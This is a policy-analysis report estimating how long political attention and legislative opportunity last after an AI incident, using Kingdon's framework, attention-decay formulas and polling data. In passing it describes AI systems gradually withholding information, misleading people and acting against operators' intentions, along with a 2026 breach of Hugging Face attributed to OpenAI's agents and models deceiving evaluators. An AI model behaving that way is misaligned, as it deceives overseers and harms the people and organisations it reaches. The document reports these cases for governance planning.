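# How Long a Policy Window an AI Incident Would Open

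## What a policy window is and how an AI incident could open one

A policy window is a limited period in which a government can adopt a measure that was politically out of reach before. Political scientists use the idea to explain why a legislature can ignore a problem for years and then quickly pass a law on it. Oil spills are a standard example. The US Congress had long been deadlocked over spill legislation when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law the next year.

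Some people who work on AI governance expect an AI disaster to do the same for AI law. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argue that fast progress on international rules may only become possible after a crisis, which could create a "narrow opening". The length of that opening matters because a treaty that takes two years to negotiate would come too late if governments lost interest after ten weeks.

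### Kingdon's three streams

The theory of policy windows comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, he asked why some issues reach the top of the US government's agenda and most never do. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon saw three separate "streams" of activity that run at different speeds and can come in any order. He disagreed with the obvious picture of policymaking as a sequence in which officials notice a problem, civil servants draw up options, and politicians choose one.

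In the problem stream, officials can give serious attention to only a few of the conditions in the world. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes Kingdon's routes to that attention: indicators (statistics that track a condition), feedback from existing government programmes, and focusing events (crises, disasters or powerful symbols that suddenly draw attention to a condition). On a crowded agenda, even a major event may not hold attention unless it confirms a worry people already had.

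The policy stream contains proposed solutions. Researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest groups float ideas at lunches, in papers and at hearings, and other specialists criticize and revise them. Kingdon called the mixture of ideas a "policy primeval soup" and this slow process "softening". An idea survives if it would work technically, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost, is acceptable to the public and has a reasonable chance with elected politicians. Many ideas are older than the problems they end up attached to, because their backers already had a solution and went looking for a problem.

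The politics stream is whether those in power have the motive and opportunity to act. It consists of the national mood as politicians read it, pressure from interest groups, and which party holds which offices. Sitting politicians sometimes change their minds, but in many cases action requires a change of government or of the balance in Congress.

A window opens when the three streams meet. Attention without a workable proposal leads only to hearings and speeches, a finished proposal is not taken up until there is a visible problem, and a hostile president or Senate can refuse to act even when both are in place. The streams rarely meet because attention shifts quickly between issues while serious proposals take far longer to develop, so a proposal started after the event will usually be late. That is why Kingdon emphasized policy entrepreneurs, the people or groups that keep a proposal ready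 and push it when a window opens. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows close before anyone uses them. They also report that attention may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists. If so, having a proposal ready also helps keep the window open.

Kingdon gives several reasons why policy windows close, which Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows* summarises for campaigners. Participants may feel they have dealt with the problem, or give up after failing to get action. The event may drop out of sight, the officials who were willing to act may leave, or nobody may have an alternative to offer.

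In AI policy the streams started out badly matched. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 strategy documents that the US government curated between 2016 and 2020. The events and indicators in them overwhelmingly concerned economic benefit and geopolitical rivalry, and very few concerned social or ethical harm. Broad statements about ethics often led to no specific proposal. The documents predate the current generation of AI, so they are poor evidence of today's mood, but they illustrate the general difficulty that an incident can change the problem stream overnight and leave the other two roughly where they were.

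A planner can learn from Kingdon's framework what has to coincide for a policy window to open, but not how many weeks the coincidence will last. The framework has also spread widely partly because its terms are loose enough to fit almost any political system. Cairney and Zahariadis, who cite a count of 311 applications between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, ask whether scholars can define those terms precisely enough to measure their effects.

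### Focusing events and the attention cycle

Kingdon left "focusing event" vague. Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, gave the term a narrower definition in 1997 so that researchers could measure such events. Under his definition, which DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, quote in full, the event is sudden and relatively rare. People can reasonably call it harmful or see in it the possibility of future harm. The harm is or could be concentrated on "a definable geographical area or community of interest". Policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously". This last condition matters because officials who hear first have time to settle on an explanation or a quiet fix before anyone asks them for one.

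Birkland's full term is "potential focusing event", because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will get. Many such events change nothing. School shootings in the United States, for example, capture the agenda but seldom lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on highly divisive issues, rival groups may flood the debate with their own version of the problem to keep their opponents' version out. They also cite work by Kristin O'Donovan suggesting that single events tend not to open windows, and that windows open as experience of the same problem accumulates. That finding is a reason to doubt that one AI incident would change the law.

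Public attention that arrives suddenly also fades. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Anthony Downs, 1972), the classic account of how it fades, predates Kingdon's book and describes an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages. In the pre-problem stage, a problem exists but alarms only some experts or interest groups. A dramatic series of events then brings "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", when the public is frightened but confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people gradually realise that the fix is expensive and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit a great many people (Downs's example was the car). Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, others suppress thoughts of the problem because they find them threatening, and others get bored, usually while a newer issue is entering the alarm stage. In the post-problem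 stage, the issue sits in a "twilight realm" of lesser attention with occasional revivals.

Downs thought the problems most likely to go through this cycle share three features to some degree: only a minority suffers from the problem, the arrangements that cause it significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not, or is no longer, exciting to watch. An AI incident looks like a good candidate. Its direct victims would probably be few compared with the number of people who use AI, the companies involved are rich, and there is little left to film once the system is switched off. Downs gave no durations for the stages and said they vary by issue.

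DeLeo and colleagues say that Birkland, unlike Downs, allows an event to cause lasting institutional change. This contrast seems overdrawn, because Downs wrote that the institutions and programmes created during the burst of interest almost always persist, and often have some effect after the public has moved on. Birkland and Downs agree on the point that matters most for planning, which is that a short burst of attention can produce lasting institutions or programmes if somebody gets them adopted in time.

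### Three periods that people confuse

"The window" can refer to at least three periods. The attention window is the period when the event gets enough attention that politicians feel pressed to respond. The legislative window is the period when a bill responding to the event has a real chance of passing. A longer implementation period follows, when agencies write rules, hire staff and enforce what the legislature adopted.

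| Period | Opens | Closes | Visible sign of the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention window | The public learns of the incident | Politicians no longer feel pressed to respond | Weekly news stories and searches settle near their level before the incident |
| Legislative window | A responding bill gains sponsors who can move it | The bill passes, fails or runs out of time | A signature, a lost vote, or the end of the legislature's term with the bill still pending |
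| Implementation period | The law is signed | Agencies finish the tasks the law gave them, or lawmakers cancel those tasks | The last required rule takes effect, or a repeal or loss of funding ends the work |

The sign for the attention window is the weakest of the three. Researchers can't directly observe how much pressure a senator feels, so they count news stories or searches, and those counts can fall a long way while a committee chair still cares a great deal. The end of a legislative window is usually on the public record, although a bill can have no real chance of passing for months before its formal end.

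The political scientist Herweg, who adapted Kingdon's framework to the European Union, offers some support for separating attention from legislation. Herweg splits the meeting of the streams into "agenda coupling", which gets an issue onto the agenda, and "decision coupling", which gets a measure adopted. An issue can achieve the first without the second. DeLeo and colleagues instead treat the two periods as one, holding that policy can change only during the short time when a disaster and its clean-up still occupy the press and the public. Their own example of the *Exxon Valdez* fits that poorly, because the law passed the year after the spill, when public attention had probably faded.

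An invented example shows how much later one period can end than another. Suppose that on 3 March 2027 a software company discloses that its AI scheduling agent switched off medication alarms in forty hospitals and that eleven patients died. The story leads the news for three weeks. By 12 May coverage is back to its earlier level, so the attention window lasts ten weeks. On 20 April a senator on the relevant committee introduces a bill that would make companies report such failures. It misses that year's defense authorization, a must-pass bill that Congress adopts every year and to which members can attach other measures. It gets into the next one, which the president signs in December 2028. The legislative window is therefore open for 20 months and closes 19 months after the attention window. The law gives an agency 18 months to write the reporting rule, which takes effect in June 2030.

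A campaigner who thought the window closed when the headlines stopped would have stopped work in May 2027 and missed the vote. It would be just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that every proposal had the 20 months that the reporting bill had. If a second group wanted something much more contentious, such as a licence requirement for every advanced model, and could get it only while senators were frightened, it would have had about ten weeks.

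### Which AI incidents would count

Wilkinson and colleagues use the three categories of AI risk in the 2025 International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. Loss of control, which they mention as a possible crisis of its own, belongs in a separate category here because it tends to become visible in a different way. The four kinds rate equally on damage but differ a lot in how well they meet Birkland's conditions.

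Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm. An AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down a city's hospitals would easily meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but investigators might need weeks to establish that AI was involved, and until then the public would see only a cyberattack. An outbreak of a pathogen that terrorists designed with AI help might not meet the definition, even if it killed far more people than any event that does. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, because experts had expected a pandemic, it unfolded slowly and it was not confined to one place. An engineered outbreak could fall outside the definition for the same reasons. But DeLeo and colleagues also found that COVID-19 profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the press, and that fast outbreaks such as Ebola in 2014 can act much like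 a sudden shock. An event that doesn't meet Birkland's definition could therefore still open a window, though evidence from oil spills and earthquakes would be a worse guide to how long that window would last.

A malfunction is unintended harm from a system that nobody meant to misuse. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an autonomous weapon that misidentifies its target and an AI-run energy grid that fails in a cascade. Such incidents are the clearest candidates for opening a policy window because they have a date, a place and identifiable victims, and everyone hears about them at once.

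Loss of control fits the definition of a focusing event less easily. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines loss of control as models departing from their authorised limits so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, one of the researchers in the interview, expects it to come gradually, with a model first withholding information, later misleading people, and later still acting against their intentions, while looking normal most of the time. There would then be no single day on which everybody finds out. Her group proposes five severity levels for tracking it, and the ability to reverse course may start to break down at the step from level three to level four. A discrete break-in by AI agents, such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,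 by OpenAI's agents, has an identifiable victim. Such events can meet Birkland's definition even if the damage is modest, because he counts the possibility of future harm. For the same reason, a warning shot, an AI incident that falls short of catastrophe and shows that a worse one is possible, could be a focusing event.

Systemic failure arises from society's dependence on AI as a whole. If the main AI providers all went down together and their outage stopped banking and food distribution, the shock would be sudden and public, but so widespread that it would only loosely meet Birkland's condition of a definable area or community. A slow weakening of institutions would not qualify as a focusing event because it would not be sudden.

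Laboratory findings usually fail too, because specialists typically know of the behaviour well before the public does, similar papers keep appearing, and no particular town or profession is the victim. The lack of injuries isn't the reason, since a paper that shows a model deceiving its evaluators still reveals possible future harm. The IST researchers note that some of these behaviours have already appeared in products on the market, where people often dismiss them as "glitches".

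Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of jobs, reach governments through indicators instead. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* gives the example of opioid deaths in the United States, which doctors began to report in the early 2000s and which drew more attention from policymakers over time. It adds that officials often ignore changes in statistics. Slow harms can still lead to laws, but they have no starting date from which to count how many weeks a policy window lasts.

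### The quantity to estimate

More precisely, the question is how long after an incident's disclosure, in weeks or months, a government can still adopt a given measure.

The window's length is counted from disclosure because a company may know of an incident for weeks before anyone else does, and political pressure cannot begin until the public hears. The window ends on the last day the responsible body could still realistically approve a measure. That day depends on the measure, so one incident produces windows of different lengths. A president can sign an executive order within days if willing, a reporting requirement can wait for the next defense bill, and a treaty needs several governments to stay interested at once. For some measures the length will be zero because the politics stream never changed.

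Time spent drafting a measure uses up part of the policy window. If a measure has 30 weeks from disclosure and its backers need 20 of them to write a text that specialists will accept, they have 10 weeks left to get it passed, while a group that already has a finished text has all 30.

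## Turning an attention half-life into a window length

The length of an attention window depends on how high attention peaks, how fast it falls, and how low it can go before politicians stop feeling pressure to respond. These three numbers are enough to calculate the window in days. Researchers have measured peaks and rates of decline after many disasters, but the level at which politicians stop feeling that pressure is a guess. A bad guess can shrink the estimated window from two months to about a week.

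### The simple formula

Suppose attention, measured in something countable such as news stories per day, halves every h days. If it peaks at A₀, its level t days after the peak is

A(t) = A₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the attention half-life. Let A* be the threshold, the level at which politicians stop responding. The window closes on the day T when attention has fallen to A*. Setting A₀ × 2^(−T/h) equal to A* and solving for T gives

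T = h × log₂(A₀/A*)

The logarithm is the number of halvings between the peak and the threshold. If the peak is 16 times the threshold, attention has to halve four times (to 8, 4, 2 and then 1 times the threshold). With a half-life of 7 days, that takes 28 days. T starts at the peak, so to get the time since disclosure, a planner has to add the days attention took to reach its peak.

If the incident draws twice as much attention at its peak, 32 times the threshold, attention has to halve once more and the window grows by only 7 days, to 35. If the peak instead stays at 16 times the threshold and the half-life doubles to 14 days, all four halvings take twice as long and the window grows by 28 days, to 56. Gaining those 28 days through a bigger peak alone would take a peak 256 times the threshold. In this model, keeping a story in the news in its third week lengthens the window a lot more than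 making the first week's headlines bigger.

Twitter attention to Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in 2017, had a low peak and declined slowly. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2020) tracked mentions of Atlantic hurricanes by name in a sample of about a tenth of all tweets from 2009 to 2019. At its peak, Maria's hashtag was about a ninth as common as that of Irma, which struck Florida the same month. But Maria took roughly 170 days to collect 90% of its first year's mentions, compared with about 15 days for Irma.

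### How fast attention falls at first

Measured half-lives are mostly well under a week in the early days. Lugos and Gruppi (2026), in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, collected 126,602 online articles on twelve US disasters and attacks between 2019 and 2025, following each event from a week before it began to 30 days after. Daily volume peaked on day 5, at 8% of the articles for disasters and 9% for violence, and returned to a baseline of about 3% after ten days. They give no half-life, but a fall from 9% to 3% in five days implies roughly three days. If articles were spread evenly over the 38 days, each day would have 2.6% of them, so a return to 3% probably means that coverage had become average for the period, not that it had stopped.

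Readers lose interest faster than that. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, used daily views of English Wikipedia articles about earthquakes, air crashes, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of notable people between 2015 and 2020. They fitted a curve to the 300 days after each event. In the early phase, views fell at a rate between 0.39 and 0.45 a day, depending on the kind of event. Dividing ln 2 (about 0.69) by those rates gives half-lives of 1.5 to 1.8 days. The sample left out events whose page views peaked five or more days after they happened, so the sample is a poor guide to an incident whose cause comes out slowly.

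The death toll of a crash seems to affect how high attention peaks but not how fast it declines. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2016) studied views of English and Spanish Wikipedia articles on air crashes. Among English-language articles on crashes that killed more than about 40 people, the peak rose with the number of deaths. The rate of decline showed no significant relation to deaths in either language, and the initial fast decline usually ended within 3 to 10 days. By the simple formula, a deadlier crash therefore adds few days to the window.

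Published half-lives are not always comparable. García-Gavilanes and colleagues report values from 0.3 to 24 days for English articles, but they define "half-life" as one divided by the slope of the decline. If they used natural logarithms, their values are about 1.4 times as long as views take to halve. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025) gives country averages of 4 to 15 hours, but it measures how long a video takes to collect half of its first day's views. This measure is always less than 24 hours, and it describes one video rather than a whole story.

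With a half-life of 1.7 days and a peak 16 times the threshold, the attention window would last about a week. With the same peak, the ten-week window in the invented hospital example would need a half-life of 17.5 days. None of these events involved AI, and AI news may fade at a different speed, but ten weeks looks too long if attention keeps falling at its early rate.

Older measurements may also overstate today's half-lives. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, found that a hashtag stayed among Twitter's 50 most used for 17.5 hours on average in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Peaks stayed about as high, but the rise and fall got steeper. They found similar acceleration in Google searches, Reddit comments, cinema tickets and books, and explain it with a model in which people produce and consume content faster and so tire of each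 topic sooner. T is proportional to h, so if half-lives also fell by a third, windows would shrink by a third. It is far from certain that they did, because time in a top 50 depends on competition from other topics as well as on the topic's own decline. Wikipedia traffic showed hardly any acceleration, so half-lives from the page-view studies may be less outdated.

### The long tail

After the first week or two, attention stops halving every few days and declines more slowly. In Igarashi and colleagues' data, this change comes 10 to 11 days after the peak. The GDELT Project, which indexes world news, found that coverage of disasters in Nepal and Vanuatu fell exponentially, then levelled off about 14 days after the disasters began. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) separates the burst of mentions after a public figure's death from a constant background level.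 The burst dropped below that level after 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter.

Attention can fall very slowly in the slow phase. Igarashi and colleagues describe this phase with a power law, with attention proportional to t^(−0.3), where t is days since the peak. A power law has no fixed half-life. With that exponent, attention halves each time t grows about tenfold, so the slow part on day 100 is still about half its day-10 level.

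A two-part curve from Candia and others (2019) is easier to calculate with. They devised it for attention to things like songs, films and scientific papers, and Arnold and colleagues applied it to hurricanes. It assumes two groups of people. The first loses interest at rate p and passes some of its attention to the second at rate r. The second group loses interest at a slower rate, q. Written with half-lives, total attention is

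A(t) = F × 2^(−t/h₁) + S × 2^(−t/h₂)

F and S are the sizes of the fast and slow parts at the peak. The fast half-life h₁ is ln 2/(p + r), the slow half-life h₂ is ln 2/q, and the slow part's share of the peak is r/(p + r − q).

For hurricane hashtags, the fast half-life averaged 1.3 days and the median slow half-life was 23 days. The fast and slow half-lives were 2.5 and 30.6 days for Harvey, 1.0 and 20.0 for Irma, and 4.1 and 43.4 for Maria. When Arnold and colleagues fitted a single half-life to each storm, the median was 5.3 days, which describes neither phase, and the fit was poor for the storms that got the most attention. They speculate that the fast phase comes mostly from people in the storm's path and the slow phase mostly from reporters and non-profit staff who cover or work on the response. If they are right, the slow phase matters more to a planner than its size suggests, because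 politicians are more likely to keep hearing from people who work on a problem.

An invented case shows how far the simple formula can miss. Let attention peak at 16, with 12 in a fast part that halves every 2 days and 4 in a slow part that halves every 28. Total attention falls by half in the first three days. A planner who takes three days as the half-life will predict a short window, whatever the threshold:

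| Threshold | Window by the simple formula (half-life 3 days) | Window by the two-part curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 days | 8 days |
| 2 | 9 days | 28 days |
| 1 | 12 days | 56 days |

The simple formula works reasonably well when the threshold is high enough for attention to cross it during the fast phase, but it is badly wrong when the slow part starts above the threshold. If the slow part had started at 0.5 instead of 4, with the same peak of 16 and threshold of 1, it would have had little effect and the window would have closed after about nine days.

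The tail also weakens the lesson about peaks. If both parts of the curve double and the threshold stays at 1, the window grows by one slow half-life, from 56 days to 84. García-Gavilanes and colleagues found that initial attention predicted long-term attention well for large crashes but not for small ones. A very severe incident could therefore open a longer window, because its bigger peak would come with a higher tail.

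Coverage of US disasters has a tail of this kind. The Journalist's Resource summarises a study in which 62.8% of disaster coverage appeared in the first 30 days. If coverage decays exponentially, that share implies a half-life of about 21 days, seven times the rough figure from the articles that Lugos and Gruppi collected. The studies cover different events and outlets, but much of the difference probably comes from the tail, which Lugos and Gruppi's 30-day sample cuts off. National outlets in the disaster study covered a disaster for 178 days on average, excluding Hurricane Katrina.

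Both curves assume that the event is over when the decline begins. Pew Research Center's *100 Days of Gushing Oil* describes most disasters as "one week wonders" in the news, but the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico took up 22% of US news space from 20 April to 28 July. The oil kept flowing for most of that time. For an incident with continuing harm, it makes more sense to measure the decline from when the harm stops.

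### Second shocks

A second shock adds new attention to whatever is left from the first. Suppose equal shocks arrive every τ days, each adding A₀, and each shock's attention decays with half-life h. Just before a new shock, the most recent one has shrunk to A₀ × 2^(−τ/h), the one before it to A₀ × 2^(−2τ/h), and so on. After many shocks, the sum of these leftovers tends to

A₀ × 2^(−τ/h) / (1 − 2^(−τ/h))

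With a half-life of 14 days and a shock every 28 days, attention from each shock falls to a quarter of its peak by the time the next arrives. After many shocks, the attention left just before the next one approaches 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, or a third of one shock's peak. If that peak is 16 times the threshold, attention is four times the threshold just before the second shock, and later low points rise towards about five times the threshold. The window therefore stays open as long as the shocks continue.

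By the same sum, attention stays above the threshold after many shocks if the gap between them, τ, is less than h × log₂(1 + A₀/A*), which is 57 days in this example. A single shock would keep the window open for 56 days, so as a rule of thumb each shock has to arrive before the previous one's window would have closed.

New events can revive interest in old ones. *Memory Remains* (2016), a study of air crashes on Wikipedia, found that the Germanwings crash raised views of the article on an earlier crash, American Airlines Flight 587, for several days, although neither article linked to the other. Political debates can also revive interest. *Effects of signalling tax evasion on redistribution and voting preferences* shows that searches for the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, jumped on 3 April 2016 and surged again in May. The study attributes the second surge to political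 debates such as the Brexit campaign.

The assumption that the shocks are equal is doubtful. In the hurricane data of Arnold and colleagues, Irma's hashtag peaked about a third higher than the hashtag for Harvey, the hurricane just before it. Maria followed about a week after interest in Irma began to fade, and its hashtag reached only a ninth of Irma's peak. The study counted English tweets, and Maria hit a mainly Spanish-speaking island and knocked out 95% of its cell towers, so fatigue may not explain the drop. But Maria was the deadliest of the three, so a planner can't assume that a worse shock will draw as much attention as the one before it.

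If the shocks shrink, the window eventually closes. This example has the same 14-day half-life, 28-day spacing and first peak of 16 times the threshold, but each shock is half the size of the one before. Attention just before the second, third and fourth shocks is 4, 3 and 1.75 times the threshold. It falls below the threshold on about day 111, the day before the fifth shock. The window still lasts almost twice as long as it would have after the first shock alone.

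### The threshold, and what attention leaves out

None of these studies observed the threshold, because counts of articles or page views don't show the level at which a senator stops caring. The threshold presumably differs between politicians and between measures. Under simple decay, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of four changes T by only two half-lives. On the two-part curve in the table, the same error changes T from 56 days to 8. Calculating T for several thresholds and planning for the range is safer than picking one.

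More importantly, attention is a poor stand-in for willingness to legislate. *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2023) compared daily activity before and after US shootings over roughly a decade. Heavily publicised shootings caused large jumps in searches about both gun control and gun rights. They also raised petition signatures and donations, which take more effort than a search, but only on the gun-control side. Even so, federal gun law rarely changes much, and the paper cites research finding that state gun laws become less restrictive after mass shootings, the opposite of what a planner would have predicted from the attention data alone.

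The simple formula can also get the timing wrong. In the articles that Lugos and Gruppi collected on violent attacks, "legislation" became a prominent word only by day 30, almost three weeks after the volume of coverage had returned to its baseline. Debate about laws may be starting just as the formula predicts the window will close.

Legislation can also drive attention. National coverage of the 2017 Las Vegas shooting vanished faster than that of the Orlando nightclub shooting or Hurricane Harvey, according to The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence. A gun measure prompted by the shooting had quickly stalled in Congress, and The Trace suggests that broadcasters would have mentioned the shooting far more often if Congress had kept considering the measure. If so, h depends partly on what legislators do, and a half-life estimated from events where every bill failed early would be too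 short for an incident that prompts a bill Congress keeps considering.

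## How fast attention to AI news events has faded

Published figures give a half-life of attention for only one of the best-known AI stories since 2022, the release of DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and they cover just three days of its decline. For the others, either coverage kept growing or nobody seems to have published a usable count. Opinion polls are more common, but few pollsters asked the same question shortly before and after an event.

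### Five AI events

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and attention went on rising for months. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December (about 24 a day) and 2,716 in February (about 97 a day). The last eight days of November had about 22 a day, so coverage barely rose in the first month after the release, and most of the growth came after New Year. The study attributes part of that growth to further launches, such as Microsoft's new version of its Bing search engine in early February. For air crashes, by contrast, the jump in Wikipedia views came within five days of the article's creation in 73% of cases, according to data from García-Gavilanes and colleagues.

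Coverage also stayed high after ChatGPT's release, so there is no half-life to report for it. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the outlets it followed published an average of 132 AI articles a month in the six months before the release and 842 a month after it. Some had barely covered AI until then. At Fox News, for example, only about 1% of the articles in the collection came from before the release.

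*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles about AI, found that most made no central argument about risk. From January 2023, articles about short-term risks increased sharply, and those about long-term risks increased more modestly.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter about the dangers of AI. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) treats the letter as one of several moments that put fear of AI into public debate. There seems to be no published count of how coverage of the letter rose and fell. A count of all AI news would do little to isolate attention to the letter, because GPT-4 came out the same month.

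DeepSeek, a Chinese company, produced the clearest spike. Its media mentions passed 63,000 on 26 January 2025, according to Bulldog Reporter (2025), a public relations news site. Newsbytes.PH reported that worldwide Google searches for the name rose fiftyfold in the week to 27 January. Both series stop at about the peak, so they don't show the decline. Visits to DeepSeek's website fell from 49 million on 28 January to 40.8, 34.1 and 29.2 million on the next three days, according to TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*. This implies a half-life of about four days, slower than the early decline of page views after disasters. But the visits include people using a new product as well as people curious about a news story, so they are a weak guide to how fast attention to an incident would fade.

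DeepSeek stayed in the news after the spike ended. The media-analysis firm CARMA studied 12,000 AI articles from 2025 and found DeepSeek in 19% of them (*OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, 2026). If the articles were spread evenly over the year, only about 8% of them appeared in January, so more than half of the articles naming DeepSeek must have appeared later. Many of those probably mentioned it only in passing, as a competitor.

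Again, no published series tracks attention to the Grok scandal of early 2026, in which users had the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI make sexualised images of real people. CARMA studied 6,006 AI articles from January to June 2026 (Marketing-Interactive, 2026), but findings for the whole half-year can't show how quickly attention to one scandal faded.

There is data on the tone of AI coverage after the Hugging Face breach, but not on its volume. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible. Doglu (2026), in *AI Reputation in Media*, summarises CARMA's study of the following months. Positive articles fell from 47% of AI coverage in the first half of the year to 32% in July to September. In September, fear made up 38% of the emotional signals CARMA recorded and excitement 32%, the first time fear had been ahead. The number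 of articles in CARMA's studies can't be used to measure the volume of coverage, because it averages almost exactly 1,000 a month both for 2025 and for the first half of 2026, which suggests that CARMA draws a sample of roughly fixed size.

The story also restarted more than once. The technology newsletter Platformer wrote that it "roared back to life" after three outside researchers published a 91-page report on how the attack had worked. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a thread that neither company was acting responsibly. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), the thread went viral, and days later CBS, the BBC and the Guardian covered a senior safety researcher's estimate that AI had a better than one in ten chance of killing everyone within ten years. On 12 September the Hindustan Times ran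 the headline *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026). Within a few more days, AI led the evening news on ABC, NBC and CBS, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026), a hostile account from a conservative media monitor.

Coxon resigned 54 days after the first disclosure. News articles on disasters imply that attention halves about every three days. At that rate, it would have halved 18 times by the resignation, leaving almost nothing of the July peak. Even at the 23-day half-life of the slow part of hurricane attention, only a fifth would have remained. September's coverage must therefore have been mostly new attention. It is hard to say how much of it the breach caused, since the resignation and the one-in-ten estimate were about AI companies in general.

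### Did July 2026 change opinion?

Americans answered the same questions at different dates in four survey series. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) draws on a yearly survey, and in March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated questions from April 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 people, 1,241 of whom answered both. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* comes from a series that began in October 2024.

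| Series | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
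| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | I oppose new data centers in my area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Rutgers | I am angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (July 2026) |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the breach. Annenberg finished interviewing on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's statement. Rutgers interviewed from 5 July to 1 August, so its later figure mixes people who had heard of the breach with people who could not have, and its earlier figure is more than a year and a half old. The Quinnipiac comparison ends in March, and a yearly question like Gallup's can't show which month people changed their minds.

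Polls show that opinion was already bad before July. The share of Quinnipiac respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose 11 points in the year to March 2026, and the share expecting it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Gallup's 39% is close to the 40% it recorded in 2023, before the figure fell for a while. A planner who saw only the 2025 and 2026 numbers might credit a summer incident with what was a return to an earlier level.

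Annenberg's two surveys, taken four months apart, are the best baseline for anyone who repeats the questions later. Between them, views on regulation and on AI's overall impact changed by less than the margin of error, as did the share of respondents who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI (78%, then 76%). Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points over the same period, so surveys of this size can detect a real shift. If the breach changed views on regulation by a similar amount, a third survey in the autumn should have been able to detect it.

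Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports an autumn Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. An earlier poll suggests that most already thought so before the summer's breach. In October 2025, nine months before the breach, YouGov found that 53% of adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, as SmarterArticles notes. The two polls differ in wording and method, so comparing them can't show how much opinion changed.

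The tone of the news is also an unreliable measure of public opinion. In CARMA's research for the first half of 2026, which included a survey in 19 countries, public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30% over the year while trust signals in media coverage fell from 35% to 26%, according to Marketing-Interactive.

### Worry and salience

Salience is how important people find an issue compared with others. Someone can tell a pollster that AI may end civilisation and still vote based on food prices, and a politician who wants to be re-elected has to care about the issues that decide votes.

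AI did poorly on this measure all year. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in the spring on which three issues would matter most to voters in the November midterm elections. Inflation and the cost of living got 93%, the economy 74% and health care 37%. AI and data centers together got 6%, ninth of the ten issues listed, with hardly any difference between the parties. These are staffers' guesses about voters, but they may matter more for a policy window than voters' actual priorities, because staffers advise the lawmakers who decide whether to respond.

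The ranking of voters' top issues was much the same after the breach. In October, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reported Gallup's finding that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities, which puts AI no higher than fourth. The Pew Research Center found that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The day before the election, less than two months after AI had led the evening news on three networks, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that the economy and living costs were also well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey.

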